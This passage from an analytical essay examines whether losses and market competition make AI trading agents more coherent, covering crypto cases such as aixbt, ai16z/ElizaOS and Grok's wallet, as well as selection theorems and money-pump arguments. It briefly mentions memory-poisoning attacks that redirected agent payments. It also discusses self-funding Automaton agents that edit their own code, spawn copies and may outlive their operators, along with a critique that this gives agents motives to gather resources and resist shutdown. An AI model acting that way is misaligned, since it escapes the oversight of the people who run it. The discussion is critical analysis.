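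The number of paying customers would be a better measure, but that number isn't public. According to Plisio's *AIXBT Explained*, access to aixbt's private research terminal long required holding 600,000 tokens, and the project added a paid subscription in mid-2025. Those 600,000 tokens cost about $565,000 at the token's peak, $56,000 on the day of the theft and $7,500 by November 2026. The falling price could therefore have brought in customers who couldn't afford the terminal before.

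Yu and colleagues found that aixbt managed only $3,393 in November 2025, less than one cent per token holder. They give no earlier figure, so the theft, withdrawals and falling prices could each have contributed to the low balance. They also class aixbt as an adviser, so the people who bought its token were not funding its trades.

### ai16z: $2.7 billion in tokens, $23 million in the treasury

The ai16z project began in October 2024 as an investment fund with an AI agent modeled on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It raised money on a platform called daos.fun, where people buy a fund's tokens and the manager trades on their behalf. If the fund succeeds, investors can redeem their tokens for its assets or sell them on the market, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million*. In principle, this tied the token to the agent's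 results much more closely than in aixbt's case.

In practice, the token's value was only weakly connected to the treasury. The token's total value peaked at $2.7 billion, while the treasury never held more than $23 million. That is about $118 of token value for every dollar in the treasury. OAK Research's *A closer look at Ai16z (AI16Z)* (2025), written two weeks after the peak, noted that the token had no use beyond governance and warned against relying on speculation to support its price.

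The project took the name ElizaOS in early 2025 and replaced its token that autumn, giving holders six new tokens for each old one. The table multiplies the new token's price by six to make it comparable with the old token's.

| Date | Price per original token | Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $2.48 at the peak | $23 million at its peak |
| March 2025 | About $0.20 | No figure |
| November 2025 | $0.24 at the new token's high | $138,957 on November 30 |
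| February 2026 | $0.0075 | No figure |
| August 2026 | Founder declares the token "dead" | Remaining money goes to a legal settlement |

The February price comes from CoinMarketCap's *elizaOS price* and is 99.7% below the peak.

Some of the decline was part of a general fall in cryptocurrency prices. During Yu and colleagues' study period, October 2024 to November 2025, Solana's currency fell 54% from its peak to its lowest point. Agent tokens fell an average of 93% from their peaks. CoinCheckup's *ai16z Price Chart* shows the original token down 99.77% over a year against the dollar and 99.72% against bitcoin. The switch to the new token exaggerates both figures, but they are so close that bitcoin's fall can't explain much of the token's decline.

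Bad trading by the agent can't explain the rest of the decline either. Losing its entire treasury would have accounted for only $23 million, less than 1% of the value the token lost. Agent tokens also peaked within weeks of each other, which suggests that buyers were responding to shared enthusiasm more than to any one agent's performance.

#### Where the treasury went

Yu and colleagues calculate that the treasury made a large profit, even though its balance fell by more than 99%. Both figures could be right, because the team may have moved assets out, which lowers the balance and can count as a profitable sale under the study's method. The peak balance also included the project's own token and other small coins, which the treasury could not have sold in bulk at the quoted price. Without a record of what each transfer was for, nobody can say how much of the decline came from withdrawals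 and how much from falling prices.

It is also unclear how much of the trading the AI did. A proposed class action filed in April 2026 alleged that people had operated the agent while the project advertised it as autonomous. According to Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, the complaint cited a news report to that effect from the project's first week. The complaint also alleged that 40% of the new tokens had gone to insiders and investors. The exchange rate is consistent with that figure, because six new tokens for each of the 1.1 billion old ones comes to 6.6 billion of the new supply of 11 billion, which leaves 40%.

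The founder, Shaw Walters, called the claim ridiculous but settled because the project could not afford to fight it, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The settlement took the remaining treasury and available funds. The last of the money therefore went to a group of holders because of a dispute over how the token had been sold, rather than to a better trading agent.

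Yu and colleagues could not determine from the blockchain whether agents traded autonomously, because it shows that a wallet made a trade but not whether a person approved it. Members of the ElizaOS team told them in interviews that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

#### Did the number of agents fall?

No published count shows how many ElizaOS agents were active at the peak or how many remained in late 2026. OAK Research reported more than 3,100 copies of the code on GitHub in January 2025 and treated each as a developer building agents, but many people copy code without running it. The ElizaOS developers' paper, *Eliza* (2025), measured adoption by the total market value of partner projects, which it put at over $20 billion. That figure would fall with crypto prices even if every agent kept running.

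Virtuals has a larger count, more than 17,000 agents launched by September 2025, but this includes agents that have since stopped or never traded. Yu and colleagues examined ten projects in their broad survey, and only three traded with pooled money.

The ElizaOS framework has outlasted the token. In December 2025, holders in the project's Discord were asking why the price fell every day, while developers in another channel were tracing the leak of private keys. Walters has said that he will keep working on open-source agents but will never support another token connected to Eliza. People who run ElizaOS agents with their own money can continue to do so whatever the token's price.

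Investors did not abandon AI tokens as a group, either. CoinMarketCap's *AI Tokens Lead for a Second Day as Crypto Stalls* put their total value at $25 billion in September 2026, although most of that has nothing to do with trading agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) found that Virtuals had about 90% of the total value among 13 agent projects with tokens. Virtuals requires buyers of its agents' tokens to use its own currency, so it can benefit from demand for any of them. Its large share is therefore weak evidence that its agents make better decisions.

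### Agents that stop when they can't pay

Automaton, an open-source project from a group called Conway Research, gives an agent a wallet from which it must pay for its server and its use of a language model. Conway Research's *automaton* states the rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

The software also lets an agent edit its own code and change its schedule while it runs. According to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, a successful agent can create new agents and fund their wallets. If the new agents inherit whatever made the first one successful, this would resemble natural selection more closely than the earlier cases, where agents only gained or lost money.

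Even here, the agents that survive are those whose income exceeds their costs. An agent can earn that income by trading well, but also by selling a service, attracting donations or cheating people. An agent with incoherent preferences that rarely trades may last longer than a coherent one that spends heavily on computing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent that buys its own resources might keep running after its operator has lost interest or disappeared. Nobody would then be left to patch it.

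In the Automaton project, an agent that runs out of money shuts down, which the project describes as "physics". *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* objects that this is a design choice, and a dangerous one, because an agent that must earn money to keep running has a reason to gather resources and resist being turned off. People did choose the rule, and they can suspend it by sending the agent more money. In that case, the agent's survival shows only that somebody was willing to pay for it.

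Reports of what happens to such agents are thin:

- Wang, in *Securing the Agent Economy*, describes a laboratory test of a small version of Automaton as its simulated funds ran down. The model could work out what it needed to do but wrote its commands as ordinary text, so the software never carried them out.
- Tiphis, in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, gives a first-person account of an agent that had run on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours and paid for its own computing.
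- Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports secondhand on a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each. Five stopped and one survived.

Wang interprets the first result as a kind of paralysis under financial pressure. But the model had only about 7 billion parameters, and small models often get the format of commands wrong. The slides include no comparison with the same agent when it had plenty of money, so they don't show that the shortage caused the failure. If the shortage did cause it, losses would have made the agent less able to correct itself.

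The survival of one agent in the Japanese project is weak evidence that it made good decisions, because an agent with $600 could last five months without earning anything if it spent less than $4 a day. Testing whether selection favored better decisions would require income and cost data for all six agents and for many more.

### How quickly a worse type loses its share

Suppose that agents of type $i$ hold a share $x_i$ of all the capital, and that each dollar they hold becomes $g_i$ dollars a week later. Their share the next week is

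$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{g_i}{\bar g}, \qquad \bar g = \sum_j x_j\,g_j,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average growth factor, weighted by capital. A type gains share whenever it does better than average, even if it is losing money.

Suppose two types start with half the capital each, and the better type breaks even while the worse one loses 2% a week. Over the first week the average growth factor is 0.99, so the worse type's share falls to 0.5 × 0.98 / 0.99, or 49.5%. After a year its capital is $0.98^{52} \approx 0.35$ times that of the better type, and its share is 0.35 / 1.35, or about 26%. Its share falls below 10% after just over two years and below 1% after more than four.

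This is slow compared with how fast the agents themselves change. Over the roughly ten weeks that DXAP ran, the worse type's share would have fallen only from 50% to 45%. Chance can also hide the difference. If it typically moved the gap between the two types by 20% a week, the worse type would still be ahead after a year about 23% of the time.

New deposits can cancel the effect altogether. Let $d_i$ be the week's deposits to type $i$, as a fraction of all the capital at the start of the week. Then

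$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,g_i + d_i}{\bar g + \sum_j d_j}.$$

In the table, each type starts with $1 million, and only the worse one receives deposits.

| Weekly deposits to the worse type | Its share after one year | Its share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 0% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 33% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $30,000 | 57% | 60% |

At $20,000 a week, deposits exactly replace the losses. If the better type were making a profit, fixed deposits could only slow the worse type's loss of share, because the better type's capital would keep growing. Withdrawals can have the same effect as deposits to a rival, because the winning type never gains much share if owners take out their profits whenever an agent wins.

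Deposits could also speed up selection if they went to the better type. *Toward Web 4.0* describes Recall, a platform where users commit tokens to the agents they expect to do well. Recall ranks agents by measures such as return relative to their largest fall in value. The paper's description of this system as "an ungameable meritocracy" seems much too optimistic, since past rankings in the DXAP fleet barely predicted later ones.

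### What the market selection theorems prove

The equation shows how shares change, given each type's growth rate. Economists have tried to prove which traders will grow fastest, but their answers depend heavily on their assumptions.

In *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied traders who divide their wealth among assets that pay off in different circumstances. If they all reinvest the same fraction of their wealth, wealth shifts over time to the trader who comes closest to maximizing its expected logarithm. If the assets are bets on which of several outcomes will occur, a trader maximizes this by betting on each outcome in proportion to its true probability.

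That strategy is coherent, but so are many others that do worse, and coherence isn't enough for a trader to survive in this model. A trader with accurate beliefs and a consistent utility function may be too cautious to grow quickly, and can lose to one whose mistakes happen to bring it closer to the fastest-growing strategy.

Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), let traders choose how much to save. He also assumed complete markets, which means that traders can bet on every possible event. Among equally patient traders, wealth then ends up with those who make the most accurate predictions, whatever their attitude to risk. Blume and Easley extended this result in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). In the simplest case, where each period's outcome is independent of the last, a trader's long-run survival depends on the index

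$$\kappa_i = \log \beta_i - \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q_i(s)}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ measures patience, $p(s)$ is the true probability of outcome $s$, and $q_i(s)$ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for a trader with perfectly accurate beliefs and grows as the beliefs become less accurate. Any trader whose index is lower than another's eventually loses its whole share.

Suppose a coin is fair but one trader believes it lands heads 60% of the time. The sum for that trader is about 0.02. If the traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, its wealth shrinks by about 2% per toss relative to an accurate trader's. But if the accurate trader is less patient and spends an extra 3% of its wealth each round, its own share of total wealth shrinks toward zero instead.

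Both later theorems assume that every trader maximizes expected utility, so the traders are all coherent from the start and the market selects among them by their beliefs and patience. A proof that accurate traders displace inaccurate ones under this assumption doesn't show that the market also drives out incoherent traders.

Trading agents also violate the theorems' other assumptions. The theorems allow no outside deposits, but operators can refill a wallet at any time. They also assume complete markets, and memecoin markets are far from complete. In DX Terminal Pro, an agent that thought a token was overpriced could refuse to buy it but could not bet against it. Blume and Easley showed that in incomplete markets a trader with wrong beliefs can even drive out one with accurate beliefs, for instance because the wrong beliefs lead it to save more.

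### How mistaken traders can survive

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, 1991) gives a well-known counterexample. In its model, traders who underestimate risk hold more of the risky asset and so earn a higher return on average. Under some conditions, they eventually own most of the wealth.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If an asset has an expected return $\mu$ above the cost of borrowing and a variance $\sigma^2$, a trader with leverage $L$ has a long-run growth rate, above that cost, of about

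$$L\mu - \tfrac12 L^2\sigma^2,$$

which is highest at $L = \mu/\sigma^2$. A cautious but coherent trader who uses half that leverage gets 75% of the maximum growth. Suppose a second trader has the same attitude to risk but believes that the variance is less than half its true size. It might use 1.2 times the best leverage, and it would get 96%.

Overconfidence helps only up to a point. Above 1.5 times the best leverage, the overconfident trader falls behind the cautious one, and above twice the best leverage, its growth rate turns negative. The calculation also assumes a positive expected return, but the DXAP agents lost money on average even before fees, so more leverage would generally have made them lose money faster.

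De Long and colleagues assumed that the mistaken traders don't affect prices. Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield dropped that assumption in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006). In their model, a moderately optimistic trader can still end up with almost all the wealth if the rational trader is cautious enough.

They also found that mistaken traders can keep influencing prices after their share of the wealth has become negligible. Such traders may bet heavily on extreme events, which affects what everyone else will pay for assets that do well or badly in those events. Taking money away from bad traders can therefore leave some of their mistakes in the prices at which better traders buy and sell.

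## What the cases share and what they imply for the argument from competition

The documented cases are fairly good evidence about whether losses lead to changes. They are weak evidence about whether those changes make agents coherent, because none of them includes a test of an agent's preferences before and after a loss.

| Case | Loss or failure | Who diagnosed it | What changed | How many agents it reached | Did it last? |
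|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | Fees and losing bets | Nof1 | Prompt and trading rules | Six models, then eight | Nof1 revised both again for the next season |
| DX Terminal Pro | Misread rules and fees in trials | DX Research Group | 24 revisions of the prompt | 3,505 | For the 21-day event, though some failures returned |
| DXAP | Small repeated losses and some liquidations | DX Research Group | Stops and targets on new positions | Unclear | A quota error left 24 of 35 positions unprotected |
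| Live memory trial, spring 2026 | Simulated trading losses | The agents | Stored lessons | Five | For the month of the trial |
| Lobstar Wilde | Gift of all its tokens | Its creator | Framework fix for the crash, no reported check on transfers | Operators who updated | Unclear |
| ElizaOS memory attacks | Redirected test payments | Outside researchers | One retrained test model | No known live agents | Not tested over time |
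| ElizaOS private keys | Exposed keys, no reported theft | Developers, using an AI audit | How servers store secrets | Operators who updated | No reported return, but access tokens stayed optional |
| Grok's wallet, 2025 | About 4 ether | Bankr | Block on Grok's account | One | No, a rewrite dropped it |
| Grok's wallet, 2026 | $150,000 to $200,000 in tokens | Bankr | Stronger block, default spending limits | One for the block, many for the limits | No reported failure so far |
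| aixbt | Theft of 55 ether | Its team | Servers and keys | One | Unclear |
| ai16z | Collapse of its token | Token holders | Money left the treasury | One project | Yes, the foundation is closing |

### Which failures get repaired

In most of these cases, people fixed a single visible failure within days or weeks. Small repeated losses mostly continued. Money moved partly for reasons unrelated to trading skill, such as publicity, a lawsuit or the scheduled end of an event.

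Whether a failure gets fixed seems to depend less on its visibility than on whether the software's maintainers expect it to hurt them. Lobstar Wilde's mistake was highly visible, but nobody reported adding a check on its transfers, perhaps because the mistake cost its creator almost nothing and may have brought in fees. The ElizaOS developers repaired a serious flaw although no one had reported a theft.

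DX Terminal Pro is a different kind of exception. Its agents made a small, repeated error in reading fees, which the developers found through replay tests, without waiting for a difference in profits, and corrected. A strategy that loses slightly more often than it wins is much harder to detect, and all three channels struggle to correct this kind of loss.

The cases are also a biased sample. Yu and colleagues found that projects funded by public token sales are relatively easy to observe, because tokens leave records on the blockchain and give their holders a reason to watch. An agent that one person runs privately and switches off after losing $500 leaves almost no trace. The table therefore probably overrepresents dramatic thefts relative to quiet withdrawals of money.

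Memory may also be more useful than these cases suggest. Most accounts of repairs come from developers, who know what they changed. When an agent skips a bad trade because it read an old note, this usually goes unreported.

### What a memory can do for a circular trader

The trader described earlier prefers token A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a 1% fee per swap. Suppose the harness stores a note that swapping A for C started a losing circuit, and the model follows it.

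The trader still trades C for B and B for A, but the note has broken the loop by stopping it from trading A for C. The trader doesn't quite have a consistent ranking, because if it ranked A above C it would also trade C directly for A, and it still refuses to. But all four steps of the argument from competition have begun to happen: the trader lost money through incoherence, the loss caused a change, the change reduced the incoherence, and the change will last as long as the harness keeps showing the model the note.

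The note covers only one pair of tokens. DX Terminal Pro's 12 tokens make 66 pairs, and the roughly 100 contracts available to the DXAP agents make about 4,950. The note doesn't help with a loop that runs through other pairs unless the model draws the general lesson.

The trader may also store the wrong lesson. If all three tokens rose 5% during the circuit, the account would show a gain of about 2% despite the fees, and the memory could record the swaps as a success. Counting the result in units of A would reveal the loss, but the harness or the model would have to make that calculation.

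The note might come from the operator instead of the agent. *AllPath* (2026) describes a stock-trading agent that keeps its lessons in plain text files. The agent can change them only through a tool that rejects text resembling an injected instruction and logs every edit, but the operator can edit them directly. If an operator noticed the loop and wrote the note, a person would have done the learning, even though the correction reached the model through memory.

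### What a patch leaves in place

A developer could instead bar the trader from repeating swaps. Suppose software enforced DX Terminal Pro's 40-minute wait before buying back a token.

In this loop, the trader buys back each token two swaps after selling it. The rule therefore allows two swaps every 40 minutes, or three an hour. The trader loses half its stake after 69 swaps, which takes 23 hours under the rule. At DX Terminal Pro's usual 12 to 15 decisions an hour, it would take about five.

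A permanent ban on buying back any token works better. The trader swaps A for C and C for B, and then has to stop with 98% of its stake left. It still prefers A to B, and if the developer lifts the ban, it will buy A at once. The ban also stops sensible trades, such as buying a token back after its price has fallen.

The patch has made the trader hard to exploit but no more coherent. The loss has caused a lasting change, but the third step of the four-step argument has failed. Someone who saw only the trades would find this hard to detect, because a trader with consistent preferences who ranked B first would also end up holding B.

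### Whether the developers count as part of the agent

One response is that the model, the harness and the developers should be examined together as a single system. On that view, the system has become more coherent, because it no longer spends money on trades that return it to where it started.

Much of an agent's ability comes from the software around the model. In an internal test by Barton and colleagues, Claude 4 built 87% of token swaps correctly in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 built 96% correctly in March 2026. With a harness like DX Terminal Pro's, the figure rose to 99.9%. The test measured whether transactions were correct, not whether the model's preferences were consistent, but consistency could also come from the model and software together.

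The combined system's preferences then depend heavily on the developers. In DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues found that a user's sliders mostly overrode the written strategy when the two conflicted. At the lowest activity setting, insistent written instructions raised trading only from 1.51% to 3.95% of turns. In DXAP, the written strategy often overrode the frequency slider. A user with the same contradictory wishes could get an agent that rarely trades from one system and one that trades often from the other.

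A group of developers can also be incoherent. Three people who each rank A, B and C consistently can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote. The ElizaOS team similarly gave conflicting advice about version 1.6.4, though each recommendation made sense for the problem it addressed.

Including the developers also weakens the argument from competition as a forecast. If the agent's consistency depends on a rule in the harness, the prediction holds only while that rule is running. Moving the model to a different harness may bring back the circular trader, much as Bankr's rewrite brought back a danger that an earlier block had removed.

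### What capital can select

An operator could also take the trader's money away. This certainly ends its losses, and the remaining capital belongs, on average, to slightly more coherent agents. How much the average improves follows from the equation for capital shares in the previous section. Let $z_i$ measure the coherence of agents of type $i$, for instance as the share of three-way comparisons in which they show no cycle. In one week the average, weighted by capital, changes by

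$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,z)}{\bar g} = \frac{r\,\sigma_g\,\sigma_z}{\bar g},$$

where $g$ is the growth factor, $\bar g$ is its average, $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_z$ are the standard deviations of growth and coherence, and $r$ is the correlation between them, all weighted by capital.

If all agents are equally coherent, $\sigma_z$ is zero and average coherence can't change, however much money moves. It also can't change if coherence makes no difference to profit, because $r$ is then zero. Suppose $r$ is 0.1, weekly growth varies by 20%, coherence varies by five percentage points and $\bar g$ is close to 1. Average coherence then rises by about 0.1 percentage points a week, as long as the differences between agents persist.

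In DXAP, Barton and colleagues found that stable differences between individual agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage, though these differences probably came largely from users' settings. An investor could use the differences to avoid reckless agents, which is worthwhile but has little to do with circular preferences.

The base models may offer less variety. Nearly all the DXAP agents ran on one model, and different models can have the same biases. In a separate experiment that Barton and colleagues describe, researchers rebuilt real market situations and rotated 383 token names through them over 18,560 model calls. The models picked tokens named after animals more often, even when their explanations cited only market data. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen showed similar biases, so moving money from one of these models to another would do little to remove the bias. A trader that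 cares only about returns should ignore a token's name unless it predicts the price.

Operators would also have trouble identifying the agents with circular preferences. Suppose one agent in ten has such preferences and always loses money, while the others lose as often as the vaults in DX Terminal Pro did. If operators close every losing account, 88% of the closed accounts will belong to agents without circular preferences. If they then start new agents on the same base model, about a tenth of the replacements will have circular preferences.

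### Thornley's objection

So far, the example has assumed that incoherence costs money. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that this is not true of incoherence in general. He examines the theorems cited as proof that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and finds that none of them proves it. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

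| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences meet the four conditions | Any mention of losses |
| Savage | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book | An agent can be led into a sure loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | Any limit on preferences |
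| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some suitable probabilities | A reason for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

A broader definition of "coherence theorem" than Thornley's wouldn't supply a theorem that covers all four conditions. It may be a fairer use of the term, though, since some of these results do connect avoiding a certain mistake with a certain kind of consistency.

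Money-pump arguments try to fill the gap, and Thornley's main objection to them concerns completeness. An operator might ask an agent for both growth and safety without saying how much of one is worth how much of the other. The agent may then have no ranking between a safe portfolio, A, and a risky one, B, which would violate completeness.

Having no ranking is different from indifference. Adding a dollar to A would make an indifferent agent prefer A. An agent with what philosophers call a preferential gap may still have no preference when a dollar is added to A or taken away from it.

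That seems to make it easy to exploit. The agent holds A and swaps it for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. Then it swaps B for A minus $1, since it doesn't prefer B to that either, and ends up a dollar poorer than when it started.

But its preferences never required both swaps. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it would refuse A minus $1 and keep B.

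The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its own preferences. Thornley shows that it doesn't, given that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can reason backward from them. In the simplest case, the proof is short:

1. The agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. Since it saw this choice coming, at least one of Y and Z must be no worse than X in its eyes. Otherwise it would have taken X.
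2. The rule could force it to act against a preference only by forbidding Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaving it with Z, which it likes even less than Y.
3. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then by transitivity X is better than Z. Both options would then be worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen (2023) developed a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Such agents can't be described as maximizing expected utility, so an agent can avoid exploitation without being fully coherent.

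### What the rule does for a circular trader

Thornley's proof doesn't cover the circular trader, whose strict preferences are not transitive. In Gustafsson's version with an upfront payment, a trader that refused to pay and followed Thornley's rule would turn down the next offer, B, because it likes B less than A minus the payment. It would then refuse C, which it likes less than B, and keep A for free. But it prefers C to A, so the rule makes it act against its preferences when it refuses C.

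Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions rely on completeness, so they are undermined if completeness fails. This is true of the argument for full transitivity, but Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments* does not need completeness. The argument from competition is therefore strongest against agents with cyclic preferences and much weaker against agents that only leave some options unranked.

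The rule also depends on a record of the options an agent has refused. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about Gustafsson's book, suggests that an agent could remember its position and plan around the trap. But many trading agents, including Lobstar Wilde and those in Alpha Arena, have limited memory. A language model that has no record of once holding A can't refuse A minus $1 on that ground, so the harness would have to keep the record.

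### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson gives a money pump designed for agents with preferential gaps. In terms of the two portfolios, an agent that holds A faces up to four offers and knows all of them in advance:

1. Pay $1 and keep A, which ends the series, or go on.
2. Pay $2 and keep A, which ends the series, or go on.
3. Take B, which ends the series, or go on.
4. Take B minus $1, or keep A for free.

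The agent reasons backward. At the fourth offer it has no preference, so it might take B minus $1. To avoid that risk, it would take B at the third offer. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between A minus $2 and B. Again it has no preference, so it might pay the $2. To avoid this risk, it pays $1 at the start for something it could have kept for free.

An agent that follows Thornley's rule escapes because, after turning down the first offer, it can't accept the second, worse one. If it also turns down B, it can't take B minus $1, so it keeps A.

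Gustafsson therefore has to show that the rule is unreasonable. He argues that a rational choice depends only on the options still open. By the fourth offer, B is no longer available, and the fact that the agent could once have had it is a sunk cost. If the agent has no preference between A and B minus $1, it isn't irrational to take B minus $1. The agent should foresee that it might do so and take precautions.

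Many people will find this unconvincing, since the agent can avoid the problem by choosing A when the time comes. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking whether advanced AI systems will in fact have complete preferences. The sunk-cost point matters less for Thornley's question, because competition would tend to preserve a rule that prevents losses without requiring the agent to act against its preferences, whether or not philosophers think rationality requires it.

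Another reply is that an agent following the rule ends up with complete preferences, because once it has given up A for B, it treats A minus $1 as worse than B. But that depends on the agent's history, since an identical agent that started with B and had never turned down A could still trade B for A minus $1. A single utility function over portfolios can't explain both choices unless it assigns B and A minus $1 the same value.

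A utility function that also covered the history of each trade could explain them, but coherence in that sense would predict almost nothing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that with enough freedom in describing utilities, even an agent that does nothing counts as a utility maximizer.

Incomplete preferences may have a different problem. Suppose an agent can't rank apples against oranges, and compares gambles by the average number of each fruit. It will prefer a coin flip between three apples and three oranges to getting one apple and one orange for certain, because the flip gives 1.5 of each on average. Yet it may prefer neither three apples nor three oranges to one of each, in which case it prefers the gamble without preferring any of its possible results to the sure thing. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough set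 of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both the independence condition and a principle that rules out this pattern. That is a reason to think something is wrong with incomplete preferences, but it does little to support the argument from competition, because no competitor makes money from the pattern.

### The best case for the argument from competition

Even if trading agents can't correct themselves, their developers also compete. A company whose agents keep paying for nothing will probably lose customers to one whose agents don't. Developers can also find problems before anyone exploits them, as the ElizaOS audit did, so competition can lead to fixes before agents lose money.

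They may also come to prefer general repairs. If a local patch costs $c$ and a repair that removes all circular preferences costs $G$, the general repair is cheaper once there are more than $G/c$ loops to patch. With local patches at $500 and a general repair at $50,000, that threshold is 100 loops. An agent that trades thousands of assets, buys services and signs contracts could reach it quickly, while one that trades 12 tokens may never reach it. Cheaper programming may delay the switch if it lowers the cost of local patches more than that of the general repair.

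Checking a model for circular preferences is inexpensive. Testing it on every pair among 12 tokens, with 20 tries per pair, would take 1,320 answers. At the average cost per situation in DX Research Group's replay test, those answers would cost about $26 for Qwen3.7-Plus and $650 for Claude Fable 5. This would cover only one market situation, but a developer who cared about circular preferences could afford to check many.

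Retraining is the most direct route from a loss to a more coherent model. Gustafsson discusses a similar escape, in which an agent revises its preferences so that it no longer wants to make the harmful trades. He replies that if the agent has to do this to escape, something was wrong with its old preferences, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". This reply also supports the argument from competition. If developers train away the circular trader's preference for swapping A for C, the change is in its preferences and doesn't depend on a note or a ban.

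Barring the swap corresponds to another escape that Gustafsson considers, in which an agent that adopts a plan becomes unable to depart from it. He objects that this adds an option the original problem didn't contain. His objection is reasonable for a thought experiment, but real developers can add such options. Since banning a swap is often quicker than retraining the agent, competition may produce many constrained agents before it produces coherent ones.

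Training may also make a model's preferences look complete for reasons unrelated to losses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting human judgments for training, in which people have to pick one of two answers and can't call them incomparable. A model trained on such data also learns to pick one. If it later chooses consistently among tokens, the format of the data may explain some of the consistency that a proponent of the argument would attribute to competition.

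Coherence is also worth paying for only up to a point. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable, and cites Bales (2023) on how large the drawbacks of doing so can be relative to the benefits. A developer with a budget would fix only the inconsistencies that lose more money than they cost to repair. Omohundro described a similar limit with his example of the bird and the car bumper, but here the threshold depends on the developer's costs as well as on what rivals exploit.

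An experiment could test whether a trader has improved in general or only in particular cases. Developers could train a circular trader on losses from some tokens, then test it on tokens not involved in those losses, with its notes erased and the harness's trading bans turned off. If the loops also disappeared on the new tokens, the losses would have made the model itself more coherent.
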